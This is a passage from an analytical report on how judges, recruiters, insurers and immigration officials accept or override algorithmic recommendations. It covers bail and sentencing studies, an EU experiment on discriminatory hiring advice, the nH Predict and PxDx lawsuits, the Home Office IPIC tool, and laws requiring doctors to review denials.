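The most discouraging evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), which studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations and often did. Any such study lacks outcomes for detained defendants, who have no chance to miss a court date or commit a crime outside jail. A judge who detains many people might therefore be preventing a lot of misconduct or none. Comparing judges helps fill this gap. If two judges receive similar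 defendants and one releases nearly all of them, her cases show roughly what would have happened to many of those the stricter judge detained.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. If these judges had private information, they must have used it badly or let irrelevant impressions cancel its value. Albright gives an example of an irrelevant influence, noting that an earlier version of the study found judges became harsher after the police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

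The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best. A court could instead tell judges how their past overrides turned out. This would be compatible with judicial independence, but a judge who learns only about her bad releases may become harsher without becoming more accurate.

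#### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoids some of the difficulties in Kentucky. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a random selection of cases and decided the others without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports the results for 1,891 arrests. Overall, the assessment made little difference to decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it made decisions stricter for men whom it rated as risky and more lenient for women.

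In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to compare judges alone, judges with the assessment, and the assessment alone. A decision counted as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved if released, or released someone who would misbehave. The assessment did not make the judges more accurate, and following it alone would have led to worse decisions.

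The Dane County result seems to contradict the finding that 90 per cent of judges override badly. But the two studies covered different places, tools and sets of decisions. Angelova and colleagues evaluated the decisions in which judges departed from the algorithm, while the Dane County comparison also included those in which judge and tool agreed. The Dane County result also depended on the threshold at which the tool recommended cash bail. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, and a judge who ignores its harshest recommendations will then look better than the tool.

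Neither study supports a general rule about whether judges or algorithms decide better. But the trial shows that a court can introduce a score and change very little, even when the judge is fully aware of it.

### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia judges used risk scores in sentencing, which requires judges to consider more than they do in a bail hearing. The legislature wanted to keep some people convicted of drug and property offences out of prison if they were unlikely to offend again. The score identified candidates for alternatives such as probation, and the judge could accept or reject the recommendation.

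Being young raises an offender's risk score substantially, because younger offenders are more likely to reoffend. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 45-year-old for the same offence. As in Allegheny's truancy cases, better information would not settle the disagreement between a judge and the score.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined how judges used the scores. The judges paid attention to them, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But they systematically sentenced young defendants more leniently than the scores implied, and were less willing to accept lenient recommendations for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending,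 which they attribute partly to the judges' leniency toward young defendants.

Suppose a judge must send one of two burglars to prison. The 19-year-old has a 50 per cent chance of reoffending and the 45-year-old has a 30 per cent chance. The algorithm recommends prison for the younger man, but the judge sends the older one because she thinks he is more to blame. A researcher who counts only new offences will record an error because the riskier man goes free, even though the judge may have known both percentages and made the decision she intended. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges predict, because those studies didn't allow for such conflicts between goals.

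That objection is weaker for the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied. The law there requires judges to release most defendants and to consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who detained someone because she thought he deserved it would be breaking the rules. But some kinds of misconduct are more serious than others. A judge may release a man with a 40 per cent chance of missing a court date and detain one with a 20 per cent chance of committing a violent crime. If a study gives both events the same weight, she will seem to predict risk poorly, though most people would probably agree with her decisions.

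Researchers can sometimes separate a judge's mistakes from her values by comparing similar defendants. In Virginia, they could look only at defendants under 25. If a judge is lenient towards all of them but still gives her longest sentences to those most likely to reoffend, she is probably lenient towards the young on principle. If she can't tell which defendants are riskier even within that group, the principle doesn't justify her overrides.

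A consistent pattern can also be objectionable. A judge who was always harsher towards Black defendants than towards others with the same score would be as consistent as one who was always gentler towards the young, and statistics can reveal either habit. But the law allows judges to consider youth in sentencing and forbids them to consider race. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges who resist risk tools, reports that the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. Stevenson found no such effect once she allowed for different trends between regions, so the point remains in dispute.

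## Recruiters and lenders with preferences of their own

Researchers who study judges usually have to infer a judge's values from her decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 reviewers who worked in human resources (HR) or banking in Italy and Germany. Before the reviewers made any decisions, it asked them which kinds of applicant they preferred. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer account with more of the data.

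The design removed one common reason for overriding a recommendation and one for accepting it. Reviewers saw exactly the characteristics that the software used, so they had no private information about the applicants, and they did not have to justify a disagreement. Their choices could depend only on their judgement of who would perform well, their preferences among kinds of people, and the software's advice.

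### Applicants, models and reviewers

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries took the role of applicants. For the hiring scenario, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and completed 61 sums on average. For the lending scenario, they played a trust game. A lender would give the applicant 100 points, worth €4.30, which would grow to 300, and the applicant decided how many to return. On average, applicants chose to return 108 points.

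The researchers used these results to train models that predicted which applicants would be in the top 30 per cent. For each scenario they built a "generic" and a "fair" model. All the models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

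For the fair models, the researchers first tried a standard technique for reducing bias, but it didn't protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both characteristics. Experts at a project workshop doubted that this guaranteed fairness, since other characteristics can partly reveal a person's gender or nationality. The fair models also still used age, although EU law restricts age discrimination in employment too.

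In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. A recruiter earned 4 points for every sum her chosen applicant had completed, minus a wage of 100 points. A lender earned whatever the borrower returned. Only one of the 12 choices counted towards pay, and the average payment was €6.00 for recruiters and €4.40 for lenders.

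Before choosing, the professionals rated the importance of each characteristic, from irrelevant to high, and said which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17 per cent rated gender irrelevant, and 10 per cent rated nationality irrelevant. Overall, 51 per cent preferred men and 60 per cent preferred Germans, but Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians.

The researchers had already explained the task and the pay, so these answers mix values with beliefs. A recruiter who thinks Germans are faster at sums would give the same answer as one who simply likes Germans better.

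The researchers told one group that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that the fair AI minimised the influence of both, so relying on it would ensure that they did not discriminate. Participants then had to answer questions about this, including whether their AI discriminated.

### One choice on the screen

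Gaudeul and colleagues give this example of a choice with the generic AI. The grades run from −− to ++, and = is neutral.

| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | ++ | Female | −− |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | ++ | High | ++ |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
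| **Overall** | | **+** | | **−** |

The AI rates A two grades higher overall, the largest difference reviewers ever saw. A leads by seven steps in the individual rows, four on gender, two on nationality and one on age. A reviewer who wanted to ignore gender and nationality could disregard those two rows, which would leave A ahead only on age. This is a rough guide, because the method behind the grades simplifies how the model combines characteristics. But reviewers could at least see that A's lead depended mostly on his being a man.

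### How much the advice mattered

The Commission has described the main result in two ways. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024), an early news article, reported that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stressed that reviewers were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, which could give the impression that they followed both.

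Both descriptions are accurate. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, reviewers chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The rate was about the same for the fair and generic AIs. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives 55 per cent as the rate for AI advice in general, but according to the longer report it applies to the strongest recommendations.

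The applicants' results also suggest that the advice had little influence. This table uses averages from Gaudeul and colleagues to compare the applicants reviewers chose with those the AI recommended.

| Group | Hiring: sums by chosen applicants | Hiring: sums by recommended applicants | Lending: points returned by chosen applicants | Lending: points returned by recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
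| No AI | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Reviewers with an AI did no better than those without one, who did no better than chance. Those with an AI would have earned slightly more by always following its advice, an average gain of between 22 and 84 cents at the experiment's exchange rate.

Even these gains may be overstated. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 people, so the AI's predictions may have been more accurate than they would be for new applicants.

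Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the reviewers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That describes their behavior, but indifference may have caused it more than dislike of algorithms did. The reviewers could gain only cents, and participants later complained that they got no feedback on whether the AI was right. Reviewers who must explain every disagreement to a manager might follow the same advice much more often.

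The warning about the generic AI had little effect on how fair reviewers judged the AI to be. On a four-point scale, recruiters rated the fair AI 0.14 points fairer than the generic one, and for lenders the difference was 0.03. Neither difference was statistically significant. Reviewers who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so their own accounts are a poor guide to its influence.

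In an earlier experiment by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), which the Commission's researchers cite, only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. A notice that software discriminates may therefore have little effect on a reviewer who doesn't already see discrimination as a problem.

### Gender and nationality

Without AI, reviewers slightly favoured women. According to a regression by Gaudeul and colleagues, a woman paired with an otherwise similar man had about a 54 per cent chance of being chosen. Both male and female reviewers favoured women, even though just over half of all reviewers had said they preferred men. The same regression implies that German reviewers chose an Italian over a similar German about 44 per cent of the time, while Italian reviewers did so about 51 per cent of the time.

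The researchers present the corresponding results for the two AI groups only as graphs. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI. Their two accounts of the generic AI's effect differ slightly. They write in the 2024 paper that it turned the advantage into discrimination against women, but in the longer report they describe a smaller advantage overall and a reversal among male reviewers.

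A small influence is enough for either result. If strong advice in favour of a man moves choices by five percentage points, a woman's chance falls from 54 to 49 per cent. So reviewers can ignore an AI most of the time and still discriminate in a different pattern than they would without it.

It is less obvious why the fair AI affected gender bias, since it gave no grade for gender. Telling reviewers that the AI minimised gender and nationality may have reminded them that neither should count. The group without AI got no such message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message from that of the grades. German reviewers with the fair AI still favoured Germans, so if the message was a reminder, it didn't work for nationality.

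The generic AI made reviewers less likely to choose Italians. Removing nationality from the software avoided that additional harm, but nationality still affected the decision because the German reviewers had their own preference.

### Following advice selectively

Some reviewers may follow advice when it fits what they already believe or want and discount it otherwise, which researchers call selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this happened in their experiment, based on the finding that reviewers followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own.

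But, as with the Austrian advisers, reviewers might have made the same choices without the advice. To find selective adherence, researchers have to check whether advice has more effect on the decisions of reviewers whose preferences it matches than on those of other reviewers.

Suppose that without AI, reviewers who prefer men choose the man in 55 out of 100 pairs of one man and one woman, and reviewers who prefer women choose him in 45. An AI that favours men then starts to advise them. If only the reviewers who prefer men listen, the figures become 60 and 45, and the gap between the two groups grows from 10 to 15. If everyone listens a little, the figures become 60 and 50, and the gap stays at 10.

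The experiment's results look more like the second case. Reviewers' stated preferences were related to whom they chose, but about equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. There is therefore little sign that preferences determined which reviewers followed the AI's recommendations.

The comparison by nationality is inconclusive because Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in one place that the generic AI's bias against Italians affected Italian reviewers more, and in another that it affected German reviewers more.

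The same finding bears on a worry the researchers take from Khan (2023), who argued that even an unbiased AI could help a biased reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With accurate predictions, the employer sees that she is better by only 1 and hires the man. Without them, the employer might misjudge the woman's work as 8 and the man's as 5, and hire her.

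If this had happened in the experiment, stated preferences should have mattered more with the fair AI than without it, but they didn't. The test was weak, though, because participants hardly used the AI, so it could do little to improve their judgement.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence more directly. They gave Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first study, participants showed no automation bias. In the second, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

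The participants in both studies were ordinary citizens, in a setting where citizens can make such decisions. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory effects in childcare benefits cases. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in their training or in what they expect to have to justify.

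Other officials do seem to be selective. Selten and colleagues (2023), in research summarised by the Commission's team, found that police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. This differs from following ethnic stereotypes, since an experienced officer's intuition may contain useful information. But it still means that the software's advice is least likely to have an effect when the officer is wrong.

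*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends that studies of recruitment measure whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups of applicants than for others. An average rate of agreement could hide this pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among citizens.

### The reviewer, the employer and the law

A recruiter's decision can serve her own values, her employer's or the law's. In the experiment, she was also the employer because she kept the profit from the person she hired, so her choices can't show what she would do if her employer wanted something she considered unfair.

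An employer's interests can conflict with the law. In the hiring scenario, applicants recommended by the generic AI completed 64.8 sums on average, compared with 61.2 for those recommended by the fair one. An employer who cared only about output and trusted these figures would choose the generic AI, which discriminates.

A bank's software might lower women's scores because women in its records repaid slightly less. A loan officer who accepts the lower scores serves the bank's profits but takes part in discrimination. If he overrides them to treat women and men alike, he acts on the law's commitment to equal treatment, though the bank may lose some money. The bank could not use its override statistics to tell him apart from a colleague who overrides scores to favour her compatriots. This example does not settle which standard of fairness the law requires a reviewer to follow.

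Drawing on interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues report that these participants generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it reflected company strategy. One German participant said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people".

Thirteen volunteers can show how some professionals think, but not how common the attitude is. Most were Italian, and only seven people, all from the Italian groups, attended the workshops. The report's tables are inconsistent about whether the German interviewees worked in HR or finance. The participants were also describing what they would do, and the experiment had shown how unreliable such accounts can be.

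The full sample, however, leaned slightly towards fairness. After making their choices, the 1,411 professionals rated what had mattered more to them on a scale from 1 (choosing good performers) to 4 (giving everyone a fair chance), and the average was 2.7. Both findings could be true if people care about fairness when they decide for themselves but set it aside when they act for an employer. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), also cited in the report, found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, and interpreted this as a shift of responsibility to the authority that directs the decision.

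If the volunteers are typical, a company can't rely on its reviewers' consciences to correct a discriminatory system. It would have to tell them that it wants such corrections and when to make them. Participants asked for this guidance, and most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination. If the company prefers the discriminatory result, better guidance won't help, and someone independent of the company has to examine the decisions.

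Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides and final decisions as well as testing the software. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues (2018), which found that managers who appeared to make exceptions more often made worse hires on average. That supports monitoring. But as with Virginia's judges, a measure that counts only one outcome can make a deliberate choice, such as refusing to discriminate, look like a mistake.

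Monitoring can at least show at which stage a bias enters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender fairness of the AI's list of candidates, the recruiters' assessments of that list, and the selection after recruiters have searched for more candidates themselves. If women were well represented on the list but not among the candidates recruiters accepted from it, changing the software would not solve the problem. But recruiters in the study choose whether to look at the recommendations, so those who use the AI may already differ from those who skip it.

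## Insurance and immigration reviewers under pressure to agree

In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters could reject the software's advice without writing a justification or displeasing a manager, and the advice had little influence on them. An employer can require a justification or discourage disagreement and still tell its staff that the final decision is theirs. Critics accuse two American health insurers and the UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, of doing this.

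### How an employer makes disagreement expensive

Suppose a reviewer at a health insurer works 480 minutes a day. Software recommends approving or refusing each request for care. She needs one minute to agree and ten to override, because to override she must look up records and write a justification. In the model of bail judges, the burden of overriding was just a number, but her employer sets it through the forms she must fill in and the number of cases she must finish.

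If she handles *N* cases and overrides a share *r* of them, her work takes *N*(1 + 9*r*) minutes. The highest override rate she has time for is therefore

*r* = (480/*N* − 1)/9.

The last two columns of the table assume that the software is wrong in one case out of ten and that she overrides only wrong recommendations.

| Daily quota | Overrides she has time for | Wrong recommendations | Errors she lets through |
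|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 31 | 20 | 0 |
| 300 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 400 | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| 480 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The reviewer overrides 10 per cent of recommendations when her quota is 200, and 2 per cent when it is 400. The software, her skill and her formal authority are the same in both cases. A manager who saw only the lower rate might conclude that the software was right 98 per cent of the time.

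The example favours the employer by assuming that she can recognise every error within the first minute. In practice she would often have to read the file to find out whether anything was wrong. Each override also leaves her less time for others. If she spends her spare time on difficult cases in the morning, a patient whose file arrives at four o'clock has a worse chance of getting one than a patient with the same illness whose file arrived at nine.

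Much of the damage comes from the nine extra minutes that each override takes. If an override took two minutes instead of ten, the reviewer could meet the quota of 400 and correct all 40 errors with 40 minutes to spare. An insurer that wanted more corrections could therefore simplify the form instead of hiring more reviewers.

A quota limits how closely a reviewer can look at each case. Managers can also set targets for the decisions themselves, such as a maximum number of overrides or an average length of stay in a nursing home. These targets give even a reviewer with plenty of time a reason to agree with the algorithm.

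A duty to give reasons can encourage either refusals or approvals, depending on which decisions the reviewer must justify. If she must justify every departure from the software, a recommendation to refuse will usually stand. But if she had to justify every refusal, approving would be the easy choice whatever the software recommended. An employer that requires reasons for only one kind of decision, as Allegheny County did, also learns little about mistakes in the other kind.

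As with Austria's advisers, the reviewer is less likely to form her own view if the screen shows the recommendation before the doctor's notes. If her employer forbids her to show the prediction to the patient's doctor, the doctor can't point out what it missed.

Discipline makes the other pressures harder to ignore. Managers don't need to use it often, since firing one reviewer for missing a target can show the whole office that they could lose their jobs for the same reason.

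### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Many older Americans receive their government health insurance, Medicare, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, such as short-term nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility.

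The families of two dead patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict. According to the summary of their complaint in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool uses a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares the patient with a database of 6 million others, and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. Such an estimate could be good on average and still be wrong for a patient who catches an infection in the second week. A reviewer could be useful in such a case, because somebody at the bedside would know about the infection.

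According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, dates the target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline.

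If nH Predict estimates 20 days, one per cent is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would leave no room for even one extra day. It is unclear whether managers applied the target this way or averaged over a caseload. If they averaged, an employee with 50 patients at 20 days each would have about ten extra days to distribute. She could give two patients with complications five days each. Even if she had equally good reasons to extend a third patient's stay, she could do so only if another patient left early.

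The families also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions, even when a patient needed more care. They say it told employees not to share the tool's reports with doctors and patients who asked about extending care, because the reports were proprietary. No court has yet decided whether either claim is true.

The company denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*) that the tool is a guide for informing providers about the care a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions depend on the criteria of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, and the terms of the member's plan.

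This reply is compatible with the reported target. A doctor could apply the Medicare criteria in every case while the predicted date determined when staff asked the doctor to consider ending coverage. The doctor would then make every decision, but the tool would still greatly influence when coverage ended. A court could test the company's description by comparing the dates on which coverage ended with the dates nH Predict had estimated. If coverage nearly always ended within a day of the estimate, while similar patients with other insurers left care at widely varying times, the description would be hard to believe.

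Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth decided after about two and a half weeks of therapy that he could safely go home, although a physical therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. He appealed and lost. His family paid about $150,000 for him to stay in the facility until he died about a year later.

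### Why successful appeals don't measure the error rate

News reports often repeat the families' claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But the families also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate for all 10,000 could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent, depending on how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong.

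The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) gives better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The office examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024, and found that the insurers denied 12 per cent of them. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials.

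For every 1,000 denials, that means 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If a reversal shows that the first decision was wrong, at least 17 per cent of all denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 99 per cent, because nobody appealed the other 820 denials.

Those 820 unchallenged denials may not resemble the 180. Doctors may help with appeals only when the patient has a strong case, which would make the unchallenged denials right more often. But frail patients with no relatives to help them may give up even when their case is strong. Reversal rates also vary with the kind of care. Healthcare Dive reports that insurers reversed 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, where patients appealed about a third of denials. Rates differ between companies too. In figures quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), Blue Cross Blue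 Shield of Michigan reversed 86 per cent of appealed rehabilitation denials and Humana 14 per cent. Some of that difference probably reflects how readily each company concedes.

Reversals are also a crude measure. A count of successful appeals would include Dale Tetzloff, the second patient in the lawsuit, whose appeal extended his covered stay from 20 days to 40 when his doctor had recommended 100.

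An insurer or regulator could learn more by having independent doctors examine a random sample of all denials. The inspector general's office did this for an earlier report, published in 2022, and found that 13 per cent of denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many kinds of care, not nursing facilities in particular, but it is far below 90 or 95 per cent.

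The 2026 figures still reflect badly on naviHealth. It handled half of the requests for admission and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers processed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97 per cent of them. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, published by Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own appealed denials. Because almost all appeals succeed, the initial denials mainly affect patients who don't appeal.

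These figures concern admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about ending a stay. They also don't show what part, if any, nH Predict played. The inspector general asked whether insurers were properly training and supervising their contractors, so the insurers' conduct was in question as well as that of individual reviewers.

### Where the UnitedHealth lawsuit stands

The families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law did not bar their breach-of-contract claims and allowed them to continue, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid premiums for a promised claims-review process and would not have paid as much if they had known nH Predict would replace it.

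On this theory, who made the decisions matters more than how accurate the predictions were. UnitedHealth could lose even if the tool were fairly accurate, if it had promised members that people would make the decisions and they didn't, and it could win with an inaccurate tool if its doctors did make them.

UnitedHealth holds most of the evidence about that. On 9 March 2026, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested. They include records on how the company built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' judgement, and who sat on its internal AI Review Board. If the company complies fully, the plaintiffs will be able to question the people who set the targets as well as the staff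 who tried to meet them.

In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the plaintiffs' experts had until mid-September to report. By early October 2026 no court was known to have ruled on whether the case could go ahead for all affected members, or on whether nH Predict had ended anyone's coverage. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

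### PxDx and denials in batches

Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", handles claims for payment. The dispute is over how much a doctor added once the software had picked out a claim for refusal. According to CBS News, the investigative news organisation ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in July 2023 allege that doctors could deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second.

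At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 83 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 145 doctors working full time for the two months. A company that employs only enough doctors for the faster pace has made ten-minute reviews impossible, whatever its guidelines say about the doctors' judgement.

One second might be enough to review a claim with an obvious coding mistake that no medical explanation could justify. But then the doctor would be approving a rule rather than examining a patient's case, and the company could say so openly. Cigna's patients allege that California law required the company to examine each of their cases individually and that it did not.

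Cigna rejects the accusation. In its motion to dismiss the case, it argued that the plaintiffs had assumed PxDx was an "illegal scheme" without stating any facts to show it (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*).

Judge Dale Drozd later ruled partly in Cigna's favour. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he found that some claims were filed too late. He also accepted that three named plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, after Cigna submitted a sworn statement disputing that the software had denied their treatment. The rest of the case continued, and in a joint stipulation of August 2026 the two sides asked the court for more time.

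The three failed claims show how hard it is for a patient to hold an insurer accountable for its use of software. A refusal letter does not have to mention PxDx, and only the company has records of which claims the software processed. A patient may therefore have to sue before finding out whether they have grounds to do so.

### IPIC and the duty to explain a rejection

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to migrants' records and recommends what immigration action officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool and describes them in *Automating the hostile environment*.

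On Privacy International's reading of the documents, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one, so they have longer to reconsider sparing someone than targeting them. Privacy International argues that officials with heavy caseloads will approve recommendations because that is less work.

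The Home Office's account appears in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's Information Commissioner on a request for more documents. The Home Office told the Commissioner that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. A person reviews every recommendation before the Home Office makes a decision affecting an irregular migrant. Once a recommendation is accepted, an official must still enter the action in a separate casework system before it starts.

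That extra step could work as a second check, though an official who has already accepted a recommendation may treat it as data entry. The lack of targets differs from what STAT reported about naviHealth. But none of this contradicts Privacy International's finding about explanations, and a general caseload target could create pressure even without a target for acceptances. The amount of pressure depends partly on the form, since choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds, while writing a paragraph for each rejection could take up much of an official's day.

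The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office told the Commissioner that IPIC only recommends which case an official should work on next, never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, conditions of immigration bail, and "returns", meaning deportations. The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's account and allowed it to withhold the remaining details because publishing them might help people evade immigration controls. His ruling was about what the public could see, so it is weak evidence on whether officials really examine the recommendations.

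Even if IPIC only sets priorities, it affects the migrants whose files it moves to the top of the list for enforcement. Privacy International says that migrants don't learn that the tool exists or that it used their data. The group also says that thousands of Home Office records have listed people with wrong names, photographs or immigration status. A recommendation based on a faulty record will look correct to an official who checks it against that same record. Allegheny's screeners could correct wrong scores partly because the underlying records were right.

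IPIC still appears to be in use. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group includes it in a report on the Home Office's use of AI, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian article. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions on the border. According to Computer Weekly, Privacy International had complained to the Commissioner in August 2025 that the Home Office's use of IPIC and of a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring broke privacy law. The Commissioner does not seem to have published a decision on the complaint.

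### Laws that put a doctor between the software and a denial

American legislators and regulators have responded mainly by specifying who may refuse care. Federal rules now forbid Medicare Advantage plans to rely on software in place of a patient's individual circumstances when judging medical necessity. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024 guidance, CMS stated that plans may use tools like nH Predict to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

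California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not base its conclusion solely on data about a group of patients.

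Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Signing refusals in batches would seem to break this law.

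Under these rules, an insurer can still let software approve requests automatically, but it has to pay a doctor to refuse one. Agreeing with the software is usually easier than overriding it, but when the software recommends refusal, agreeing now takes more work than approving the request. This probably protects patients better than a general instruction to exercise judgement, though it also makes the insurer less likely to refuse treatment that would do no good.

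None of the three sets a minimum time per case or forbids quotas. A doctor in Arizona who opened each file for fifteen seconds could claim to have reviewed it individually, and a patient would need the insurer's own records to disprove this. An employer could also use a doctor, as required, and then judge that doctor by how closely patients' stays matched the software's predictions.

The state laws also don't apply to many health plans. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would generally not help a patient in Gene Lokken's position, even in California. Many large employers pay for their staff's health care themselves, and state insurance laws usually don't govern their plans either.

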